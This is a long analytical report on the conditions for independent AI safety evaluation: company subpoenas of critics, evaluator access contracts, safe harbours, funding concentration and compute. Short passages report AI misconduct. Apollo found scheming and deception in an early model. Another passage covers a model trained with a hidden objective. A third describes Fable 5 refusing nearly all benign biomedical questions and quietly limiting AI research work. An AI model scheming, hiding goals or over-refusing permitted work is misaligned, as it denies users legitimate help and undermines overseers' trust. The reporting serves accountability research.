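His explanation covers some of OpenAI's requests. A company that accuses a rival of campaigning against it has some reason to ask whether the rival paid the campaigners. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a small group's correspondence about a state safety law, or the names of donors who had nothing to do with Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that even the suspected link to Musk looked speculative. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the non-profits' legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's own mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

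The subpoenas caused harm, whatever OpenAI intended. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, saving it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute. A watchdog without insurance must consider whether it can afford to publish its next report, even if the company never contacts it again.

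The courts gave the critics some indirect help. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge temporarily stopped OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's takeover bid and any part Meta had played in it. The court had become uneasy about how much OpenAI was demanding. The ruling did not cover the subpoenas to the non-profits. By October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that month.

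In May 2026 a jury deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk promised to appeal. The verdict did not address whether OpenAI had treated its critics fairly, and it is not publicly clear whether OpenAI ever enforced or withdrew the subpoenas. Johnston discussed his subpoena again in a 2026 interview, but Landymore reported no resolution in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

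### What evaluators accept in return for early access

Evaluators who test unreleased models are less exposed to this kind of dispute because they work with the company's consent. But Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

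METR, which accepts free use of models but no payment, has disclosed more than most about the terms of its access. Its time with a model has varied a great deal. In early 2025 it had about a week with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the release, and about three weeks with o3 that spring. A week is enough to run a prepared set of tests but leaves little time to investigate a strange result. METR's right to publish has also varied in its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

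Less is known about Apollo Research's contracts, including what any one developer pays it. Some of its findings have reached the public through the developers' own reports. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. To its credit, Anthropic published this advice when it released a later version, which it said behaved better. But readers of such reports can't tell whether a developer has left out a warning.

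A developer can also choose evaluators it likes, or bring them in too late to matter. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers strongly suspected that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was hard to settle because the pledge gave companies wide discretion over what outside testing to do and what to say about it.

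Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions, and auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. Auditors would then know in advance that they could not lose the right to publish because of an unwelcome result.

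### Hiring

Companies also weaken outside scrutiny by hiring the people who could provide it. In the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American computer science departments, as published in Stanford University's AI Index, 40.9% of new AI doctoral graduates went into industry in 2011 and 41.6% into academia. By 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia. These figures cover all of AI, and most of the graduates would never have become safety evaluators. The figures also end before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT and don't count professors who leave established posts.

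Anyone who wants to study the most advanced AI systems has a good scientific reason, as well as a financial one, to join the companies that build them. Chandar and Frazier point out that people inside the leading companies use models months ahead of the ones the public can buy. At OpenAI, they write, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour by the median researcher. A university would struggle to offer that even if it could match the salary.

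In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, to work on the character of its models. He had written a long study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. His new employer has a stake in how people see the risks he writes about, though there is no sign that Anthropic hired him to keep him quiet, and he may well do more good there.

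Some companies have tried to control what people say after they leave. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it. Former employees are among a company's best-informed critics, so such agreements can suppress evidence that no outside test would find.

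### How a safe harbour would work

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises, covering lawsuits and suspended accounts, to researchers who test released models. The proposal would not have helped Johnston, because OpenAI never claimed he had misused its models, and it does not address hiring.

Under the legal promise, the company agrees not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It waives the parts of its terms of service that would forbid the research. It also agrees to treat the work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against breaking into computers, and not to bring claims under the section of US copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith.

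Under the technical promise, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and does not restrict research just because the results may hurt its interests. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. In the first, the company lets a university, a non-profit or a public body decide which researchers get access. That body gives them its own access keys and is responsible for any misuse the company traces to those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. In the second, the company suspends accounts as usual but offers a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers, and restores them if the research proves legitimate.

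When Longpre and colleagues published their paper, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. That discretion lets a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues consider removing it the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Under their proposal, researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

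Researchers would have duties too. They may test only the systems the policy covers, though they may look for any behaviour the usage rules forbid, including hateful or dangerous answers. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. They must not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they come across personal data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

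### Who has adopted it

OpenAI was the first company to act, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues thought it remained unclear how much this covered. The extension was a real step towards the legal promise, but it did not include the independent review and appeals that make up most of the technical promise.

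Developers have adopted the legal promise most widely through the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to take legal action against those evaluators over their testing, as long as the evaluators respect users' data, do not disrupt the service and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The protection has a serious gap because it covers only evaluators the developer has accepted, which excludes a doctoral student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account.

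In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt. Several developers also pay rewards for finding jailbreaks, but often on restrictive terms. OpenAI's programme for biological risks, for example, has chosen its participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours in January 2026, which suggests that few researchers could yet rely on one. No major developer appears to have adopted both promises in full.

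### Misuse, secrecy and broken promises

Companies worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. The legal promise addresses this risk fairly well because it protects only people who can show they followed the rules. Someone who used a model to write malware and then attacked a hospital would have no defence. Longpre and colleagues argue that such a promise therefore does not make misuse easier.

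The technical promise is harder to defend because a company has to decide within minutes whether to block an account, long before anyone can establish who is behind it. Waiting gives a criminal more time, and the harm a criminal can do in that time grows as models get better at hacking. Approving researchers in advance solves much of the problem but spoils tests of whether the company would notice a disguised attacker. The appeal works better for those tests because the company can block the account at once, as it would a criminal's, and restore it when the researcher comes forward. The researcher loses a few days, and the company learns that its defences work. This only works if the appeal is quick and someone other than the company can overrule a refusal.

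Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to avoid a "liability gap", in which a careless tester causes harm and nobody has to pay for it. A company might reasonably agree not to sue over a breach of its terms while keeping the right to sue over damage to its customers.

Security is a good reason to keep unreleased models secret, but this proposal covers only models that the public can already use. Access before release will still need contracts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The full report would then go to the company's board and a redacted version to the public.

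A more basic weakness is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. A researcher who finished a test while the promise was in force could probably rely on it in court, but someone halfway through a two-year project could lose the account the project depends on. Twitter opened a generous free data programme for academics in January 2021. Musk bought the company in 2022 and ended the free access the following year, which forced many studies to stop or shrink.

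A company also can't promise immunity from criminal law. Generating some kinds of images is illegal in many places whatever the purpose, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later attorney general can change that policy. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks so that they could study bias and other flaws in AI models. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the companies' terms of service and account bans were the real obstacle.

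Legislation could deal with that obstacle. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The act was written for social media and search engines and gives researchers no general right to test AI models.

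## Funding records: who pays and what diversification achieves

Private donors pay for most independent AI safety research outside government, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, gives more than all the others combined. Tax filings, grant databases and funders' announcements are each incomplete. Form 990, the yearly tax return for American non-profits, lists their income, spending and assets but usually not their donors' names. Grant databases name recipients but leave out confidential grants and rejected applicants. Nobody publishes totals for evaluators alone, so most available figures cover AI safety as a whole, including training programmes, policy work and theoretical research.

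### The main donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

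Coefficient's grants to single organisations have grown too. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Other published figures for the Redwood and Epoch AI grants are lower, probably because they cover a single year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Redwood's grant at $36 million, and Epoch AI lists $22.7 million for October 2026, a third of its three-year total.

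The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel of advisers rates the applicants and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, up from $19 million in the 2024 round. About $29 million of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The recipients include METR ($548,000), AI Lab Watch ($371,000) and SaferAI ($311,000), which rates companies' safety practices. The recommended grant for Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, was $516,000.

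The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives a rough comparison of the donors.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn |
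| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Four smaller funds add perhaps $20 million a year. Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, perhaps because the bulletin counts a wider range of grants. But no plausible correction would change the main result that Coefficient supplied about 70% of the 2025 total and will probably supply more than half in 2026.

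The effective number of funders measures this concentration. It is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, so ten equal funders count as ten, but one dominant funder and nine tiny ones count as little more than one. By the bulletin's figures, the field had about 1.9 effective funders in 2025 and will have about 2.6 in 2026.

An organisation can also have many donors and still depend on one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million to its December 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz supplied 61% of the combined total, and the effective number of funders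 was about 2.4.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the 2025 funding of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research. But Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grant database, lists a single three-year grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the total includes that grant, Coefficient supplied up to 95% of it. Resolution is more direct, saying in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient will be its only funder at first and that it hopes to find others once it has results.

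### Governments, companies and China

Governments mostly pay for their own institutes, but the UK AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for outside researchers. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

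OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money funds more projects from a list that experts had already reviewed and does not influence the selection. This safeguard prevents OpenAI from punishing a grantee it dislikes. However, OpenAI can still decline to contribute again, and researchers who hope for another round know that.

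The fund may not last. The UK government announced in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round was coming. The project's website now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Companies also give credits for their own services. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered people studying the safety of open-weight models up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits help a doctoral student with no computing budget, but an evaluator cannot use them to pay salaries or spend them with another provider.

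Figures are available for China's AI safety research but not for its funding. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, published a report in July 2026 that counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These groups presumably depend on university and state budgets. The writer Nick Corvino says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires a foreign non-profit to either register an office or send money for temporary projects through a Chinese partner's bank account.

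### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the field lost one of its largest donors, the FTX Future Fund, within days. The fund had started that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By the end of June it had made about $132 million in grants and investments for AI safety, biosecurity and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Redwood Research never received $6.6 million that the fund had granted it.

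*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, estimates that the collapse cost AI safety about $32 million a year in grants. The amount is plausible, but the fund operated for only nine months, so any yearly figure is an extrapolation. The article is also inconsistent, giving $336 million both as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

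Some organisations also had to give back money, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments the failed company made in its last years. Effective Ventures, a charity group that housed several grant-making and training projects, agreed to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

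FTX's lawyers also sought information from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, about $6.5 million it had received. They went to court in October 2023. That same month, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant* (2023) gave the group $1.9 million to cover about a year of operations as Open Philanthropy withdrew. A solvent donor can withdraw gradually and give the recipient time to find other funders, whereas a bankrupt donor may leave it without an expected grant and facing a legal claim against its savings.

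### Redwood's $22,060

Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents the fall as a sign of how fragile outside scrutiny is, but notes that a grant cycle may have ended. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* support the grant-cycle explanation for most of the fall.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
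|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

American accounting rules generally require a non-profit to count an unconditional promise as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the money is for later years. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months. That sum and a $1.27 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund come to almost exactly the $11.97 million in contributions Redwood reported for 2022. Redwood therefore probably booked the whole 18-month grant in 2022, although part of it was for 2023 and early 2024.

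Something similar seems to have happened in 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended another $5.3 million for Redwood around June, as well as $3 million for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood ran at the time for people from about 20 organisations. Together these grants would account for 88% of Redwood's contributions that year. Redwood received no large new grant in 2024 and paid its costs from money it had already booked. Over the four years it took in $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million.

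Redwood's spending fell by three-quarters in 2024, which grant timing does not explain. Part of the reason is probably that Constellation, which Open Philanthropy's *Constellation general support* describes as an independent research centre, became a separate organisation. Redwood also shrank. At least four of its technical staff left during 2023, and its spending on non-executive salaries fell from $2.6 million to $136,000. The filings don't show whether Redwood chose to become smaller, failed to raise more money, or both.

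Redwood was in no immediate danger, because its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered another 2.2 years of spending at that year's rate. Net assets fell by $1.1 million less than the year's deficit, and the summary doesn't explain the difference. Redwood's 2026 accounts could make its finances look healthier than they are if it records its whole new two-year grant as income that year. Comparing income with spending over several years, and then checking the reserves, is a better way to judge an organisation's financial health than looking at a single year.

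### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator spends $6 million a year, raises exactly that much and holds $3 million in reserve. Three funders supply 70%, 20% and 10% of its income. The squared shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, so the effective number of funders is 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9. The figure for the whole field in 2025 is roughly the same. If the largest funder leaves, income falls to $1.8 million, and the evaluator must take $4.2 million a year from its reserve. The reserve then lasts 3 ÷ 4.2 years, or about 8.6 months.

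If five funders each supply 20% of the evaluator's funding, the effective number of funders is five. Losing one costs the evaluator $1.2 million a year, and the same reserve covers that loss for two and a half years.

Both results assume that the evaluator keeps spending at the old rate and finds no new money. It would actually cut costs, and a new donor might act quickly. Coefficient, for example, approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. But staff with offers from AI companies may not wait until the eighth month for a new donor, so the evaluator could lose its ability to test models long before it runs out of money.

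An evaluator with more funders will lose a funder more often but is much less likely to lose all of them. If an evaluator has five funders, each with a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, and their decisions are unrelated, it has a 41% chance of losing at least one that year and a one in 100,000 chance of losing all five.

### When donors share a source of wealth

That last figure is far too optimistic if the donors' fortunes depend on the same companies. If a crash in AI shares made all five cut their gifts by 80%, the evaluator's income would fall to $1.2 million and its reserve would last seven and a half months, which is worse than losing the 70% donor in the first case. If the chance of such a crash is 10%, the evaluator faces a 10% chance of this outcome, however many such donors it has.

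A standard statistical formula estimates how much stability several donors provide when their gifts tend to rise and fall together. If *n* equal donors' gifts have an average correlation of *r*, they provide as much stability as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) unrelated donors. With a correlation of 0.5, five donors are equivalent to about 1.7 unrelated donors, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

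Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety donors, but their investments overlap. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, the investors it named included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). People or organizations behind five of the seven funders in the first table invested in the same AI company in the same round. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows that Coefficient also holds investments in AI. The rise in the effective number from 1.9 to 2.6 therefore overstates how much safer the field's funding has become.

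New money will probably strengthen the link. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. It had pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that many of the newly rich will turn to a few advisers such as Coefficient and Longview. If they do, those advisers will also influence where many separate fortunes go.

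*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether lost funding would matter much in that case, since money for safety is worth less if AI development slows. That seems too relaxed about funding for evaluators, because existing models would still be in use after a crash and a company short of cash might be tempted to spend less on safety.

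The size of the donors' fortunes is a better reason not to worry about a crash. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion at the listing price. After an 80% fall it would still be worth $15 billion, many times what the whole field spends in a year. Donors that rich could keep paying evaluators through a crash if they wanted to, especially if they had already sold some shares. FTX's donors could not do this because the business itself failed.

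An evaluator that wants real diversification has to look at where its donors' money comes from. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with doing this by finding donors outside the usual network, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. The source of donors' money has also been a concern for MIRI, which thinks a fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced gifts from donors who had been generous in boom years.

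### What studies of other non-profits find

Research on non-profits in general only modestly supports diversification. Tuckman and Chang proposed in 1991 that a charity is more likely to cut its services after a financial shock if it has few sources of income, small reserves, thin surpluses and little administrative spending to trim. Hager tested these measures on American arts organisations in 2001 and found that they helped predict closure for some types of organisation but not others.

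Carroll and Stater (2009) followed American non-profits from 1991 to 2003 and found that those with more varied income had steadier revenue. Hung and Hager (2019) combined 258 estimates from 40 studies and found a small positive link between diversification and financial health. Well-run organisations may find it easier to attract several kinds of income, so diversification may not explain all of this link.

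Some evidence also supports concentrated funding. Frumkin and Keating (2011) found that non-profits with concentrated income spent less on administration and fundraising. Chikoto and Neely (2014) found that concentration was associated with faster growth in financial capacity. Foster and Fine (2007) looked at 144 American non-profits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most had grown by relying mainly on one type of funder, such as government or corporate donors, and becoming good at dealing with it.

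These studies fit the AI case imperfectly, because most measure the mix of gifts, fees, government grants and investment income reported on tax forms. They rarely count the separate donors, so an evaluator funded by five foundations would look as concentrated as one funded by a single billionaire. The evidence on the administrative work of diversifying applies better, since every extra funder wants its own application and reports.

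American academics are finding out how much work it takes to combine small grants after the government's grant terminations. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) describes an environmental scientist who tries to fund a large project through small foundations and calls it "a ton of work". For a small evaluator, three or four substantial funders whose money comes from unrelated sources may be better than a dozen minor ones.

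### Do evaluators serve their donors' views?

Some critics of donor funding say that donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay for research that makes AI look dangerous. Others say that donors who own shares in AI companies pay for research that lets those companies carry on. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues for a version of the second view, using SaferAI as an example. Tallinn, SaferAI's main funder, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic regularly comes first in SaferAI's ratings.

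The article also notes that Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. It reports no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient's grants since then. The overlap was closer at Redwood, whose tax filings list Karnofsky as an officer or director until November 2023, while Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

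Evaluators can reply that their findings don't follow their donors' interests. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and other experts can check METR's tests. Evaluators can also fairly say that every funder has opinions, and that a minister or a paying client has at least as much reason to want a particular answer as a donor does.

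This reply works well against the charge that donors dictate results but less well against the charge that they choose whom to fund, since a donor who funds people with similar views never needs to interfere. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, complained of "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them" after Coefficient turned down his request for $1 million. He is not a neutral source, and his project may have been weak. But if one funder supplies most of the money, its mistakes about which questions matter will skew what the whole field studies, even if every funded researcher is honest.

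In medicine, funding can affect conclusions in ways that are hard to spot in a single study. Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on drugs and medical devices and found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Most AI safety donors don't sell the models that evaluators test, so their influence may be weaker. A similar comparison for AI would need many evaluators with different funders to assess the same models, and there are still too few evaluators to do this.

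### Reserves, endowments and other protection

Adding funders is only one way to protect an evaluator, and each of the alternatives deals with a different danger.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | A late or lost grant, until the reserve runs out | A long shortage, or donors who give less because they see savings |
| Endowment | The departure of any donor, indefinitely | A fall in the investments |
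| Pooled fund | A donor who wants to reward or punish one recipient | The fund closes or changes its priorities |
| Multi-year grant | A donor's change of mind during the term | The donor's bankruptcy, a termination clause, or no renewal |
| Membership fees | The loss of any single payer | Members lose interest, or too few join |

A reserve is the simplest of these, and it helps whatever the reason for the loss of funding. It can keep work going for a while but can't replace a funder. Deng describes an oceanographer in San Diego who used "rainy day funds" to continue his research when federal money came late, though his team still shrank from 18 people to 12.

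An endowment gives an evaluator the most independence but costs the most. If an evaluator spends 4% of its endowment each year, it needs $150 million to cover a $6 million budget. A sum that large used to be unthinkable in this field, but it is slightly less than Coefficient's grant to Resolution. Coefficient has a reason to prefer spending now, because it believes that AI may transform the world within a few years, in which case money paid out by an endowment in 2040 would come too late. An endowment can also keep a mediocre organisation running for decades. And an endowed evaluator would have to keep its savings out of AI shares, or a crash could hit its investments and its donors at the same time.

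Pooled funds cost the evaluator nothing to set up, and they separate donors from recipients. But a pool is still a single funder to the recipient, and some pools are small or fragile. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns applicants that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, is in transition and may pay late.

Multi-year grants let an evaluator hire people who want job security. But funding can drop sharply when a grant ends, which is especially hard on an evaluator that has grown to fit it. Redwood and Epoch AI will both have much larger payrolls when their present grants run out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to reduce such dependence with matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. It offered $428,000 of METR's $548,000 as matching pledges. Matching rewards an evaluator for finding other donors, but if those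 donors disappear, the evaluator loses the match as well.

Membership fees are the hardest to raise. At $50 a year, an evaluator would need 120,000 members to cover a budget of $6 million, and few people will pay for technical reports on models they have never used. MIRI's 350 donors gave $1.8 million after a public campaign on a frightening subject, which would cover less than four months of that budget. Companies could pay the fees far more easily, but then the protection would depend on who sets the fees and appoints the evaluators.

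## Measurements of access to models and computing power

An evaluator with secure funding may still lack access to a model or enough computing power to test it. Researchers have measured academics' computing power several times, but there is much less information about non-profits.

### Levels of access

Outsiders do most of their testing at the first two levels in this table.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Safety question it helps to answer |
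|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Type prompts and read the answers | What does an ordinary user get? |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of prompts automatically and connect the model to tools | How often does a behaviour occur, and what can the model do as an agent? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Can a customer remove the safeguards or bring out hidden abilities? |
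| Internal activity | Read and change the numbers the model computes as it works | Does the model process a test differently from real use? |
| Full weights (the trained parameters) | Run, retrain and take apart the model without the developer's help | What could someone do who stole or downloaded it? |

Betley and colleagues (2025) needed fine-tuning access to make the discovery in *Emergent Misalignment*, which nobody could have made by chatting with the original GPT-4o. They used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 20% of the time, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers to selected questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans.

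In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded within three days. The fourth had only API access and failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, and the training data, not just the weights, helped the teams that succeeded. Still, the fourth team's failure is a reason to distrust a finding of no problems from an evaluator who could only send prompts.

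Even full weights don't include the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial model. To learn whether those safeguards work, researchers have to test the developer's live service.

Brundage and colleagues link access to four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more non-public information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

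### Blocked answers

Researchers can also learn less about models' dangerous abilities through an API than they used to, because some developers now block many requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. It gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to only a few partners.

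*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes outside testers' attempts to evaluate Fable 5. The testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the ones it refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 could do on its own. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private test because Anthropic required every user to let the company keep prompts for 30 days.

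Medical researchers had an even worse result. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 items in RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Fable 5 refused 80% of items and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%. Nearly all of these refusals cited cybersecurity. The two models scored almost the same on the items they did answer, about 37%, so the difference in refusals probably has little to do with their abilities.

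At first Fable 5 also limited some work on AI research without telling the user. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, calling the practice "appalling". Hidden limits are worse for an evaluator than open refusals, because the evaluator may record a weakness that the model doesn't have. Anthropic soon backed down. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that the company should also have given academics and non-profit researchers a version without the safeguards. Such a programme would have to check applicants' identities, but evaluators of dangerous abilities have no other way to get a valid result.

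### Computing power in universities and non-profits

Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth could use Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. The sample is small, and researchers who lack chips may have been more willing to respond.

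In a larger and more recent study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao and colleagues reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations, but there was no strong link between computing power and whether the work came from a university or a company. Academics may still have too little computing power, because a study of published papers leaves out projects that people never started, and researchers choose questions that fit the machines they have.

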